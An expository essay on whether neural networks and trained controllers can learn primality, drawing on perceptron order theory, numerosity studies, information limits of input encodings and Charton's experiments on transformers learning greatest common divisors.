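# Can a learned system recognise prime numbers? The limits on what trained networks and controllers can distinguish

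## What primality demands of a learner

A prime number is a whole number greater than 1 that is not the product of two smaller whole numbers. Every other whole number greater than 1 is composite. Researchers often use primality to test what a learned system can pick up. A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data or reward rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. The definition of a prime is short and anyone can check an answer, but primality is not a visible feature of a number.

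The odd numbers 7,917, 7,919 and 7,921 all begin with 79 and none ends in 5, but only 7,919 is prime. The first is 3 × 7 × 13 × 29, and the last is 89 × 89. The simplest way to find this out is trial division, which *PRIMES is in P* (Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena, 2004) traces back to the ancient Greeks. This method divides a number n by each prime no larger than its square root. If any division leaves no remainder, n is composite; otherwise, it is prime. Larger primes need not be tried because two factors that both exceeded the square root would multiply to more than n.

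In trial division by successive primes, the second division, by 3, shows that 7,917 is composite. The square root of 7,919 is just under 89, so showing that it is prime takes 23 divisions, by every prime from 2 to 83, each of which leaves a remainder. Those 23 divisions also leave remainders for 7,921. Only the 24th, by 89, shows that 7,921 is composite, so someone who stopped at 83 would have no more reason to doubt that it is prime than to doubt that 7,919 is.

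The last digit of a number shows whether it is divisible by 2 or 5. The sum of the digits shows whether it is divisible by 3 (for 7,917, 7 + 9 + 1 + 7 = 24), though this is already a small calculation over the whole number. In general, an exact test for primality must read every digit. Tao (2008) proved in *A remark on primality testing and decimal expansions* that a fixed share of all primes, however large the numbers get, become composite when any single digit changes. The smallest such prime is 294,001. A test that skipped one digit of such a prime could not distinguish it from the composite numbers that differ only in that digit. Other numbers are easier to rule out, such as 7,918, which is even.

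Primes thin out slowly as numbers grow. Near a number n, roughly one number in ln n (the natural logarithm of n) is prime. That is about one in nine around 7,919, and about one in 2,300 among numbers of a thousand digits. According to *How Many Primes are There?*, there are 664,579 primes below ten million, or about one number in fifteen. A program that always answered "composite" would therefore be right 93 per cent of the time in that range, so an accuracy figure means little on its own.

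Trial division is impractical for long numbers because it may have to test divisors up to the square root, which for a 300-digit number has about 150 digits. Much faster exact tests exist, including the one that Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena published. Primality is therefore decidable (a procedure can always answer the question) and practical to compute, so a learned system's failure on primes must have another cause.

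### Networks, training and controllers

A neural network is a function built from layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, adds constants and passes the results through a simple fixed function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, a large set of adjustable numbers. The number of layers, their width and their connections make up its architecture, which people usually choose before training. The transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, adds attention, a step in which each position in a sequence draws on the contents of other positions.

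A network takes only lists of numbers as input, so someone has to choose how to encode an integer such as 7,919. The list could contain its four decimal digits, its thirteen binary digits, or its remainders when divided by a few small primes.

Training a prime classifier requires a set of numbers labelled prime or not prime, and a loss that measures the network's average error on them. Gradient descent calculates how a slight change in each parameter would affect the loss, moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. Each step replaces the parameters θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient and η sets the step size. The procedure doesn't specify division, so the network ends up with whatever computation these steps produce.

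A low loss on the training examples is not enough, because a network must also generalise, which means performing well on data outside the training set. The introductory text *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026) warns that extreme accuracy on the training set can make a network worse at handling new data, a problem known as overfitting. Researchers therefore hold some data back. *Machine learning for radiative hydrodynamics in astrophysics* (2026) describes the usual split into a training set to fit the parameters, a validation set to tune the set-up and detect overfitting, and a test set, independent of both, for the final measurement.

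Some learned systems, such as game-playing agents and robot control programs, choose actions instead of labelling inputs. These trained controllers often learn from a reward, a number that scores how well things went. Training adjusts the controller's parameters to favour actions that bring more reward. A concept is a rule that sorts inputs into those that fit it and those that do not, and the reward need not specify which concepts the controller should use.

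### Four questions in one

"Can it learn primality?" runs together four questions, and people who disagree about the answer are often answering different ones.

A system can reliably recognise primes only if its input contains enough information to determine whether a number is prime. A number's full digits are enough, but its last two are not. For example, 7,919 and 7,819 both end in 19, but 7,919 is prime and 7,819 is 7 × 1,117. A system that receives only the last two digits cannot tell these numbers apart, whatever its size or training.

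An architecture can compute primality if some setting of its parameters gives the right outputs, regardless of how that setting is found. For numbers up to a fixed length, such a setting exists if the network is large enough. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) restates the standard result that a sufficiently large plain layered network can compute any yes-or-no function of a fixed number of bits.

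A small transformer can be enough to recognise primes, at least below 100,000. Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, had an AI coding agent write the weights of small transformers directly, without training them. One task was to output the smallest prime factor of a number below 100,000. A prime counts as its own smallest factor, so a number is prime exactly when the output repeats the input. The agent's best solution performs trial division in two blocks, each an attention step followed by a small layered network. Attention in the first block weights the digits by their place value to recover n as a single quantity. The layered network after it contains 65 units, one for each prime up to 316, and each responds only if its prime divides n. The smallest prime that responds suppresses the rest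 and becomes the output. If none responds, the second block copies the input to the output. The network was right on all 2,000 test numbers, which the agent had not seen while writing it. This result does not show whether gradient descent, starting from random weights, would arrive at those 65 units.

According to *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, a model may be large enough to perform a computation but still fail to learn it, because a rugged loss landscape (the loss across all possible parameter settings) can keep gradient descent away from the best solution. The example that theorists have studied most is the parity function, which tells whether the number of ones in a string of bits is odd or even. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) concludes that transformers cannot learn parity on long enough inputs, and presents this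 as a gap between what they can express and what they can learn.

The data and the reward may not require a system to learn primality. Suppose a sorting robot earns reward for dropping prime-numbered parcels into one bin, and every parcel in its training carries a number from 2 to 120. A rule that accepts 2, 3, 5 and 7, rejects all their other multiples and accepts everything else earns full reward, because the smallest composite it wrongly accepts is 121. The robot had access to every digit, its network may have had room for a longer calculation, and training earned it full reward. It can still learn a rule that classifies 7,917 and 7,919 correctly but accepts 7,921 as prime.

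Failure at one of these points is not evidence of failure at the others, although an early failure blocks the later steps. No architecture can compute the answer from an input that lacks the necessary information, and training cannot find a computation that the architecture cannot represent. But a network that fails for lack of information might do well with a fuller encoding, and a failed training run does not rule out that suitable weights exist.

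Statistical learning theory has a formal version of the first three questions. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, start from the risk of a predictor, its expected loss on inputs drawn from a given source. The lowest risk that any predictor whatever could approach, the Bayes risk, depends on what the input reveals. For a classifier of primes scored on its mistakes it is zero if the input is all the digits and generally above zero if the input is the last two. On average over training samples, the trained network's risk exceeds this floor by no more than a sum of three terms:

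excess risk ≤ approximation error + 2 × statistical error + optimisation error

Approximation error is the gap between the floor and the lowest risk that any network of the chosen architecture could reach. Statistical error is the largest gap, over all networks of that architecture, between the loss on the training sample and the true risk. Optimisation error is how far the training procedure stopped short of the best available fit to the sample. The last two terms split the question about training into whether there were too few examples and whether the procedure failed to fit them. No term covers the question about what the data require, because the risk is an average over whatever inputs and penalties the designers chose, so the parcel robot can have an excess risk of zero.

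Kolpakov and Rocke (2024) conflate these questions in *Machine Learning of the Prime Distribution*. They applied XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, to 18-bit and 24-bit numbers and judged the results no better than guessing. They took this as support for the thesis that the primes are algorithmically random, so machine learning cannot reliably predict where they fall. A sequence is algorithmically random, in the usual sense, when no program much shorter than the sequence itself can print it. The primes do not meet this definition, because a few lines of trial division can print them indefinitely. For 24-bit numbers, dividing by the 564 primes below 4,096 is enough to test any number for primality. The experiment shows that one training method failed on one task, not that the information was missing or that no learned system could do the computation.

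The stronger reading has spread anyway. *Neural Prime Sieves* (2026) treats Kolpakov and Rocke as having demonstrated that primality cannot be predicted from arbitrary integers. It then takes up a different problem, in which the network starts from a number known to be prime, receives remainders as part of its input, and judges whether certain related numbers are also prime. *Testing Transformer Learnability on the Arithmetic Sequence of Rooted Trees* (2025) notes that earlier work on classifying integers by their remainders reached high accuracy only when the researchers supplied arithmetic features along with the numbers. Supplying remainders means doing part of the division in advance, so the network is responsible for less of the success on such inputs.

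### Three standards of success

A claim that a system recognises primes also needs a range. The system might be right on every number in some bounded range, on numbers of the same size that were not in its training data, or on numbers of any size.

A correct lookup table makes no mistakes within its range, but it meets only the bounded-range standard. Such tables were once working tools. *How Many Primes are There?* mentions D. N. Lehmer's printed list of primes up to 10,006,721 and a table by Kulik, completed in 1867, that gave the smallest factor of integers up to 100,330,200. If an entry is deleted, the rest of the table offers no way to restore it, and the table has no answers for numbers beyond its range. Nobody could extend the list to all primes of up to 300 digits, since there are about 1.4 × 10²⁹⁷ of them. A network with enough parameters can also behave like a table by storing the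 answers to its training examples, and a perfect score on those examples would not show whether it had done so.

Testing on numbers held out of training rules out pure storage, but it can miss consistent errors. There are 65 squares of primes below 100,000, including 7,921. A system that wrongly accepted all of them and made no other error would still pass a random test of 2,000 numbers from that range about one time in four. Mehta and colleagues say of their own networks that a perfect test score does not guarantee correct outputs on all inputs. A reader can also check the hand-written factor-finder by following its 65 divisions and seeing why they suffice below 100,000. The reader can then see that if the input were widened to six digits without adding a unit for the prime 317, the network would accept 100,489, which is 317 × 317, as prime.

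Being right on numbers of any size is a far stronger demand. Trial division meets it only because its list of divisors can grow with the number, whereas a fixed set of units cannot grow. Learned systems can come very close to meeting such a demand and still fail. *Transformers know more than they can tell* (2025) reports on transformers trained to jump many steps ahead in the Collatz sequence, which halves even numbers and triples odd ones and adds one. The models were almost perfect on a large class of inputs but had not learned an algorithm valid for all inputs. The results for primes reviewed in *Testing Transformer Learnability on the Arithmetic Sequence of Rooted Trees* are poorer. Networks that predicted the gaps between primes, or ratios of primes, had some success over restricted ranges but lost accuracy as the numbers grew.

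## Perceiving a feature and computing a property

Networks have had more success sorting photographs into a thousand categories than recognising primes. One explanation is that the two tasks involve different kinds of concept. "Striped" is a feature, a property that partial or local evidence in the input indicates. For example, a small patch of cloth is usually enough to show that a shirt is striped. But no small part of 7,919 reliably indicates that it is prime. Primality is a computed property, which has to be worked out in steps.

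### How many points at once

In *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (1967), Minsky and Papert gave this contrast a mathematical form, which they developed in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). They studied the perceptron, an early learning machine that adds up weighted pieces of evidence and outputs yes if the total passes a threshold. Researchers already knew that a perceptron could learn any distinction that some setting of its weights could express, and Minsky and Papert asked which distinctions those were.

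They treated a picture X as a set of points, each black (1) or white (0). Each piece of evidence φ is a yes-or-no test on some of the points, with a weight α. The machine answers yes exactly when

Σ α_φ φ(X) > θ

where θ is the threshold. The order of a property is the smallest number k for which tests that each read at most k points are enough. Convexity, for example, has an order of at most 3. For every pair of points, a test checks whether both are black and the midpoint between them is white. If no test comes out positive, the figure is convex, so evidence from three points at a time settles a question about the whole shape.

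Parity has the highest order possible. With three bits, the strings with an odd number of ones are 001, 010, 100 and 111, and the even ones are 000, 011, 101 and 110. The first two bits are 00, 01, 10 and 11 once each in both groups, so a test that reads only those bits gives the same number of yeses for the odd strings as for the even ones. The same is true of any other pair of bits, and of any single bit. The scores of the four odd strings therefore have the same total as the scores of the four even ones, whatever the weights. A rule that computed parity would have to score every odd string above the threshold and every even string at or below it, which would make the odd total larger. Since the totals are equal, tests on at most two bits cannot compute the parity of three.

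The same argument works for four bits, because any three of them show each of the eight patterns once among the odd strings and once among the even ones. It extends to any number of bits, so the parity of n bits has order n. The lecture notes *Minsky and Papert's Analysis* call this the most important result in the 1969 book.

If one test may read all three bits, a solution is easy to write down:

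x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2x₁x₂ − 2x₁x₃ − 2x₂x₃ + 4x₁x₂x₃

This equals 1 for the odd strings and 0 for the even ones. The weights double in size with each bit added to a product, so a four-bit string needs a term with weight −8. Minsky and Papert pointed out that storing the weights for a long string would take more room than storing the list of patterns the machine was meant to recognise.

Counting is much easier in this sense. "At least twenty black points" has order 1, because the machine only has to add up the points. "Exactly M black points" has order 2, because the score −(m − M)², where m is the number of black points, reaches zero only when m equals M and can be built from single points and pairs. "An odd number of black points" depends on the same count but has order n.

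Primality is less extreme than parity, at least for small numbers. Suppose the numbers from 0 to 7 are written in binary, with f, t and u for the fours, twos and units digits. The score t + fu − ft is 1 for 2, 3, 5 and 7 and 0 for the rest, so it is enough to look at pairs of digits. Scoring each digit separately would not work, because the fours digit would have to count both against a number (2 is prime and 6 is not) and in its favour (5 is prime and 1 is not). This small case does not show what long numbers would require.

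A high order is an obstacle for a machine that gathers all its evidence in parallel and adds it up once, but not necessarily for one that works in layers or steps. Minsky and Papert noted that a second layer of threshold units handles parity neatly. They also proved that no fixed order is enough to tell whether a figure is connected, or all in one piece. Yet a serial machine that traces boundaries one step at a time can check a picture of a million points with a working memory of about 40 binary symbols.

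### Number at a glance

The number of items in a picture, which psychologists call numerosity, can behave like a feature because a viewer can estimate it without seeing every item, as an exact count would require. Suppose 100 dots are scattered at random and a viewer sees a random quarter of the picture. About seven times in ten, that quarter will hold between 21 and 29 dots, and multiplying by four gives an estimate between 84 and 116. The same quarter gives almost no information about whether the total is odd.

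Small changes also have small effects on a rough count. Adding one dot to 100 changes the correct count by one per cent. Going from 7,919 to 7,921 changes the number by only about 0.025 per cent, but it turns a prime into a composite. An estimate of 7,921 that is off by two is therefore very accurate about size but no help in deciding whether the number is prime.

Networks can detect approximate quantity without being trained to. Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, trained a convolutional network, which passes small filters across an image, on about 1.2 million photographs of objects. They removed the part that named the objects and showed the rest of the network 336 pictures of 1 to 30 dots. In some pictures the dots varied in size and spacing. Others kept total area and density constant, or used different shapes within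 an outline of constant area. They counted a unit as number-selective if its response varied with the number of items but not significantly with the type of picture.

Of the 37,632 units in the final layer, 3,601 (9.6 per cent) passed. Each responded most strongly to one number and less strongly to numbers further from it. A small extra network that received only the outputs of these units learned to judge whether two pictures contained the same number of items. It was right 81 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It made more errors when the two numbers were close together or large, as people and animals do.

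Number-selective units can arise without training on objects. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, randomly shuffled the weights in each convolutional layer of AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, and still found number-selective units. In the full study that Kim and colleagues published in 2021, these made up 8.5 per cent of one layer. According to KAIST Breakthroughs' *Emergence of number sense in untrained neural networks* (2021), the selectivity came from combining earlier units whose activity rose or fell with the number of dots. In a toy version, one unit is on for "at least four" dots and another for "at most four", so the sum of their outputs is highest at exactly four. Random weights will produce some such combinations by chance.

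In *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Zhang and Wu rejected the original claim. Nasr and colleagues had used seven pictures for each combination of number and picture type. When Zhang and Wu used 20, the share of number-selective units fell to about 2 per cent, and with 80 it fell to zero. With seven pictures, the test also picked out 12.8 per cent of the units in a network with random weights, which Zhang and Wu took as proof that the test was unsound.

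The criterion may explain part of the drop. A unit qualifies only if the type of picture has no significant effect on it, and with more data, smaller effects become significant. A unit that tracked number well but reacted slightly to dot size could pass with seven pictures and fail with 80. Brandes, Groot and Alhama, in *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity*, found a case that fits this explanation. They trained a network to report how many everyday objects a picture contained, and tested it partly on kinds of object that were absent from its training. It did far better than guessing among the sixteen possible numbers, though only 19 of its 37,632 final-layer units met the criterion. The information was probably spread over many units. A network they trained only to name objects did poorly on number, so they doubt that learning to recognise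 objects is enough to produce a sense of number.

*Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared whole layers instead of single units. A simple classifier reading one layer of AlexNet identified which of two pictures had more dots 84.5 per cent of the time when the network was untrained and 85.4 per cent after training on photographs. The gap widened when the classifier had to pick the picture with the larger proportion of white dots, in pairs where that picture had fewer white dots. Accuracy was 49.9 per cent with the untrained network, no better than guessing, and 60.6 per cent with the trained one. Random filters supply a rough measure of quantity, and training on photographs helps to separate that quantity from others that vary with it.

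Even a network's rough sense of number can fail when the pictures differ from those it was trained on. Zhang and Wu trained a network specifically to report the number of items, and it was right on 95.6 per cent of new pictures like those in its training set. When they let the sizes of the items vary by 50 per cent more, accuracy fell to 64.2 per cent, though it stayed at 88 per cent or higher for one, two and four items. Kajić and Nematzadeh (2023), in *Evaluating Visual Number Discrimination in Deep Neural Networks*, found that even strong vision networks could not tell large from small quantities when the test conditions differed from the training conditions. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *NumerosityVLM*, found accuracies from 16 to 84 per cent among seven models that combine vision with language. The number of items was already readable early in the image-processing part of the models,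 so the weaker models seem to lose this information before they produce a written answer.

Someone who asks whether 7,919 is prime usually presents it as a numeral, which doesn't display a quantity. Zhou, Chen and Wang (2022), in *Recognition ability of untrained neural networks to symbolic numbers*, found that an untrained network could tell handwritten digits apart, but without the size and distance effects that appear with dots. The shape of an 8 is no closer to a 9 than to a 3. Dots don't make primality visible either. A prime number of dots can't fill a rectangle with more than one row and more than one column, but checking this for 7,919 dots means trying the possible rectangles, which is trial division again.

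### What perception can represent

In *Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations* (1986), the philosopher Jerry Fodor approached the same distinction by asking what separates creatures with mental representations from single-celled organisms that merely react to stimuli. Some properties, such as light intensity, figure in laws of nature, so a simple detector can respond to them directly. But no law connects crumpled shirts, as such, to the state of a sense organ, so a creature has to infer that something is a crumpled shirt from its other properties. Fodor argued that this inference requires mental representations.

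Primality belongs in the same category as Fodor's shirt example. The ink of "7,919" acts on the eye through its shape and contrast, and the fact that the number is prime adds nothing to the effect. On Fodor's account, then, anything that reliably sorts numerals into prime and composite must be making an inference. That account is harder to apply to a built device. The transformer whose weights an AI agent wrote for Mehta and colleagues is designed to respond to primes below 100,000 as dependably as a photocell responds to light. Fodor's examples don't settle how much an inference requires, so they leave open whether the transformer's 65 divisibility units carry one out or are just a complicated detector.

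Philosophers also disagree about which properties vision represents. On a restrictive view, people see only colours, shapes, positions and movements, and everything else is judgement. Susanna Siegel argued for a richer view in *Which Properties Are Represented in Perception?* (2006). In her example, pine trees look different to someone after she learns to recognise them. Siegel argued that the best explanation is that the learner's visual experience now represents the trees as pines. A defender of the restrictive view can answer that the learner now attends to different shapes, or that what she sees is unchanged but now comes with a feeling of familiarity.

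The familiarity reply is stronger for primes. Someone who had memorised the first thousand primes, which end at 7,919, might well find that 7,919 looked different from 7,917. But the next prime, 7,927, would not look special to them. Their experience would depend on whether a number was on the memorised list, whereas the pine expert can recognise a tree she has never seen before.

Ned Block wanted evidence that relies less on introspection. In *Seeing-As in the Light of Vision Science* (2014), he turned to adaptation, in which long exposure to one thing changes how later things look. After someone watches a waterfall, nearby rocks seem to drift upwards. Emotional expressions on faces produce similar after-effects, and Block took this as evidence that vision represents more than colours and shapes.

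Numerosity passes Block's test. David Burr and John Ross reported in *A visual sense of number* (2008) that a display of dots looks less numerous to people who have just been staring at a much larger number of them. It is less clear what they adapt to, since some investigators hold that people estimate number from area and density. Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues tried to reconcile the two sides in *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines* (2020). It is hard to see how people could adapt to primality, except through some visible trait that primes share, such as the last digit of 1, 3, 7 or 9 found in all primes above 5. Composite numbers such as 7,921 (89 × 89) can have that trait too. Block's test therefore supports the claim that people see roughly how many dots there are, but not the claim that they see a number as prime.

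### The twins who exchanged primes

The best-known report of people who seemed to see primes is in *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat* (1985), by the neurologist Oliver Sacks. He described John and Michael, twins in a state hospital who could not reliably add or subtract. Sacks found them exchanging six-digit numbers with obvious pleasure, wrote the numbers down, and learned from a book of tables that they were all prime. The next day he brought the book and offered an eight-digit prime. After a pause of half a minute or more, both twins smiled. An hour later they were exchanging twenty-digit numbers, which Sacks assumed were prime but could not check. He thought the twins saw numbers directly instead of calculating.

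In *Questionable Aspects of Oliver Sacks' (1985) Report* (2007), Makoto Yamaguchi questioned the account. One difficulty is that Sacks wrote that the book went up to primes of ten digits. At a thousand to a page, the 455,052,511 primes below ten billion would fill about 455,000 pages. Lehmer's printed list stops just after the first eight-digit numbers. An ordinary table would have been enough to check six-digit numbers, so that part of the story could be accurate even if Sacks misremembered the rest. About one six-digit number in thirteen is prime, but discarding the multiples of 2, 3, 5 and 7 raises the proportion to about one in three. How much the exchange proves therefore depends on how many numbers Sacks checked.

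Even taken at face value, the report is weak evidence for perception. People name three or four dots almost at once, whereas the twins needed half a minute for eight digits and, by Sacks's account, longer for longer numbers. These delays suggest that they were working something out. Their method is very unlikely to have been plain trial division, which for a twenty-digit prime would mean dividing by those same 455 million primes. In a postscript, Sacks discussed the suggestion that the twins used modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of remainders, which would be an unusual way of calculating but still a form of calculation.

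### Primes and the manifold hypothesis

Kolpakov and Rocke, whose decision trees had found no usable pattern in the primes, concluded from this difficulty that machine learning alone is not a complete path to human-level intelligence, and an online dispute followed. They started from the manifold hypothesis, which holds that natural data occupy a small and fairly smooth part of the space of possible inputs. A photograph of a cup may consist of a million numbers, but a few quantities, such as viewing angle, distance and brightness, account for most of the differences between photographs of that cup. A network that finds those quantities can learn from a manageable number of examples. Yoshua Bengio, a leading researcher on many-layered networks, has suggested that brains exploit the same regularity. Kolpakov and Rocke took this to imply that machines can probably learn, from examples, any efficiently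 computable function that interests people, and they offered the primes as an exception.

Kolpakov and Rocke backed the claim with a challenge to learn from a record of which numbers up to 10,000 are prime and then predict the next thousand primes. Nobody had entered by early April 2024, about three weeks after the deadline, but that is little evidence about whether the task is possible. The scoring rules were a bigger problem, because they planned to average each model's results over ten rearrangements of the record. A number's place in the sequence determines whether it is prime, so a model that doesn't know how the record has been rearranged can't use arithmetic to identify the primes, and even trial division would fail.

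The main reply was that people don't recognise primes at a glance either. Someone who had never heard the definition and saw only numbers labelled prime or composite would probably do badly. People learn about primes from definitions and lessons, and they take time to work out an answer. On this view, Bengio's argument was about what brains learn to do automatically, which is more like a single forward pass, one run of a network from input to output. A defender of the challenge answered that image classifiers learn to recognise cats from labelled pictures, without being given a definition of a cat.

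That answer is correct, but it shows how the two tasks differ. Pictures of cats contain ears, fur and whiskers, so the labels can draw attention to evidence already visible. Apart from a few traits such as an even last digit, a numeral contains no comparable evidence of whether a number is prime. The primes may well be a counterexample to the idea that every interesting concept has a simple shape in the space of inputs. They don't show a gap between machines and people, because the people in the comparison calculate, while the challenge tested machines on something closer to perception.

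### When calculation becomes recognition

Practice can blur the contrast between perceiving and computing. Most adults know that 7 is prime without dividing anything, although they presumably had to work it out or learn it once. Someone who has worked with primes for years may know hundreds of them this way. The answer comes as quickly as the name of a familiar face, so the calculation has become perception if speed and lack of effort are what define perception.

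Networks blur the distinction between perceiving and computing differently. The hand-written factor-finder tries all its divisors at once, in one forward pass. The number of steps an answer takes therefore depends on who or what is answering and how much of the work can happen in parallel, not on the concept alone.

For a fixed encoding, how much part of the input reveals about the property is a more stable guide, because practice does not change it. Someone who has memorised that 7,921 is 89 × 89 still needs to see every digit. If the third digit is covered, the number could also be 7,901 or 7,951, which are both prime.

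## What information reaches the system

A trained system cannot learn to distinguish two situations that produce the same input. If one digit of 7,921 is covered, for example, even a skilled mathematician cannot work out the missing digit from the other three. Information can be lost in the same way before it reaches a trained system, when a camera crops a scene, a scanner turns ink into digits or a program cuts text into pieces.

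Suppose a sorting line carries two parcels, numbered 7,919 and 7,979, equally often. The number 7,919 is prime, but 7,979 is 79 × 101. A scanner that cannot distinguish a 1 from a 7 as the third digit sends the same reading for both parcels. A network that receives only this reading has to treat them alike, so it will be right half the time. More training examples don't help, because half of the examples with that reading are labelled "prime" and half "composite".

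Information theory has a general version of this limit. Let S be the situation, X the input and Y the system's output. The mutual information I(S; X), measured in bits, is the average amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about S. The data-processing inequality states that if Y depends on S only through X, then

I(S; Y) ≤ I(S; X)

In words, processing an input can preserve or discard information about the situation behind it, but cannot add any. The proof is short. The information that X and Y together carry about S can be split up in two ways:

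I(S; X) + I(S; Y | X) = I(S; Y) + I(S; X | Y)

The bar means "given". Once X is known, Y adds no information about S, so I(S; Y | X) is zero. The term I(S; X | Y) cannot be negative, so the inequality follows.

In the parcel example, a perfect scanner supplies one bit and the confused scanner supplies none. A scanner that reads the digit correctly half the time and otherwise returns a smudge supplies half a bit. The best possible accuracy is then 75 per cent, because the system can get all the clear readings right and guess half of the smudged ones correctly.

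The inequality applies only if X includes everything that reaches the system. If parcel 7,979 is the heavier one and the robot can feel its weight, the weight is another source of information.

Rewriting a whole number in another base loses no information, because a program can convert it back. Yet networks perform very differently depending on the base, because some bases require more computation than others to extract the answer.

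### What each encoding makes cheap

A decimal number is a sum of digits multiplied by powers of ten. To find its remainder on division by m, one can replace each power of ten with its own remainder. For 2 and 5, every power from ten upwards leaves zero, so only the last digit matters. For 3, every power leaves 1, so a number has the same remainder as the sum of its digits. For 7, the multipliers from right to left are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, repeating. For 7,917 this gives 7 × 1 + 1 × 3 + 9 × 2 + 7 × 6 = 70, a multiple of 7. For 7,919 it gives 72, which leaves a remainder of 2.

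In binary, the last digit shows only whether a number is divisible by 2, so divisibility by 5 has to be calculated. The test for 7 gets easier, because its multipliers are 1, 2 and 4, repeated. If the digits are split into groups of three from the right and each group is read as a number, the sum of the groups is divisible by 7 exactly when the original number is. In binary, 7,917 is 1 111 011 101 101, and 1 + 7 + 3 + 5 + 5 = 21, so 7,917 is a multiple of 7.

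Odd numbers can be hard to recognise, depending on the base they are written in. The last digit is enough in decimal, but in base 3 every digit matters, because a number is odd exactly when it contains an odd number of 1s. This is the parity function, which Minsky and Papert showed to have the highest possible order.

Some experimenters, including David Lowry-Duda, have given networks a number's remainders instead of its digits. Remainders make some divisibility facts explicit. The remainders on division by 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 identify any number below 30,030, the product of those primes. The number 7,919 becomes 1, 2, 4, 2, 10, 2, and a zero in the list would have revealed a factor. But 7,921 becomes 1, 1, 1, 4, 1, 4, which has no zero either, so a network would still have to work out that 89 divides it. It would also be harder to tell which of two numbers is larger from their remainders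 than from their digits.

Language models receive text as tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (Gomezjurado Gonzalez, 2026) attributes part of their trouble with multi-digit arithmetic to the way numbers are split. A model might receive 7,917 as 7 and 917, or as 791 and 7. A three-digit token is a single symbol with no visible last digit, so the model has to learn which of a thousand symbols stand for even numbers.

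Grouping digits in threes from the right makes it easier to test for divisibility by 7, 11 and 13. Because 1,001 is 7 × 11 × 13, alternately adding and subtracting the groups tests for all three primes at once. For 7,917 the result is 917 − 7 = 910, so 7,917 is a multiple of 7 and 13 but not of 11. Grouping from the left makes this test harder because a group's place value then depends on how many digits follow it. The group 791 stands for 7,910 in 7,917 but for 79,100 in 79,170.

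### Charton's experiments on common divisors

The greatest common divisor of two integers is the largest number that divides both. Finding it relies on the same divisibility facts as testing for primes. In *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, Charton (2023) trained transformers, most with four layers, to find it for pairs of integers up to a million, written as digits in a chosen base. Each epoch, or round of training, used 300,000 newly generated pairs, so the models rarely saw a pair twice.

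Charton used two scores. One was accuracy on random pairs, which makes a weak model look better than it is because about 61 per cent of such pairs have no common factor above 1. The other was how many of the greatest common divisors from 1 to 100 the model usually got right, in a test where each appeared about equally often.

Both scores depended on the prime factors of the base. In base 31, the model was right on 61.3 per cent of random pairs and identified two divisors, 1 and 31. It reached 84.7 per cent and 13 divisors in base 10, and 94.7 per cent and 27 divisors in base 30. The best of these results, 96.8 per cent and 38 divisors, came in base 420, which is divisible by 2, 3, 5 and 7. Model size made little difference. In base 30, a model with fewer than 300,000 parameters was right 93.3 per cent of the time, and one with 714 million, 93.4 per cent.

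Charton found three rules that predict almost every output:

- All pairs with the same greatest common divisor get the same answer.
- The correct answers are products of primes that divide the base.
- For any other greatest common divisor, the model outputs the largest of its correct answers that divides it.

In base 10, the model correctly identified greatest common divisors of 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 25, 40, 50, 80 and 100. When the correct answer was 15, it gave 5. For 7,917 and 7,910, whose greatest common divisor is 7, this pattern predicts an answer of 1, the same as for two numbers with no common factor above 1, even though the input contains every digit of both numbers.

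The rules also explain the accuracy figures. Two large random integers have greatest common divisor k with probability 6/(π²k²). Adding this up over all products of the primes p that divide the base gives

accuracy ≈ (6/π²) × the product of p²/(p² − 1) over those primes

For base 10 the result is 0.608 × 4/3 × 25/24, or 84.4 per cent, close to the measured 84.7 per cent. Charton's appendix uses a different formula to combine the prime factors of a composite base, which gives 88.6 per cent, a worse fit.

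The models learned divisors in groups. In base 30, one model first learned 17 divisors, each the product of one number from {1, 2, 4}, one from {1, 3, 9} and one from {1, 5}. It learned 25, 50, 75 and 100 around epoch 50, 8 and its products around epoch 220, and 27 and 54 at epoch 660.

With large bases and long training, the models also learned some primes that do not divide the base. In base 1,000, one model had learned 13 divisors after 84 epochs and then seemed to stop improving for about a hundred epochs. Between epochs 188 and 193, its accuracy on pairs with greatest common divisor 3 rose from 0.2 to 93 per cent. By epoch 220 it had learned 22 divisors. Charton compares this process to a sieve, because each new prime splits the existing groups of pairs into multiples and non-multiples of that prime.

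Changing the training examples helped more than changing the size of the model. Under uniform sampling, 90 per cent of the numbers are above 100,000, so easy pairs such as 6 and 9 almost never appear in training. Charton therefore also drew numbers log-uniformly, which makes one-digit numbers as common as six-digit ones. In further runs, he also made large common divisors more frequent, giving a common divisor k a probability proportional to 1/k instead of 1/k². The test pairs stayed the same. The table gives the number of divisors up to 100 that the best model in each setting got right.

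| Base | Uniform numbers | Log-uniform numbers | Log-uniform numbers and divisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 25 | 17 |
| 10 | 13 | 48 | 65 |
| 30 | 27 | 56 | 72 |
| 420 | 38 | 59 | 88 |
| 1,000 | 22 | 71 | 91 |
| 2,401 | 14 | 73 | 89 |

With log-uniform numbers, the base-10 model learned the divisors 1, 2, 4 and 5 in three epochs, 3 and 8 within 25, 7 and 9 within 220, and 11 within 750. The models that learned 91 of the divisors up to 100 missed only the nine primes from 59 to 97, including 89, the factor that makes 7,921 composite.

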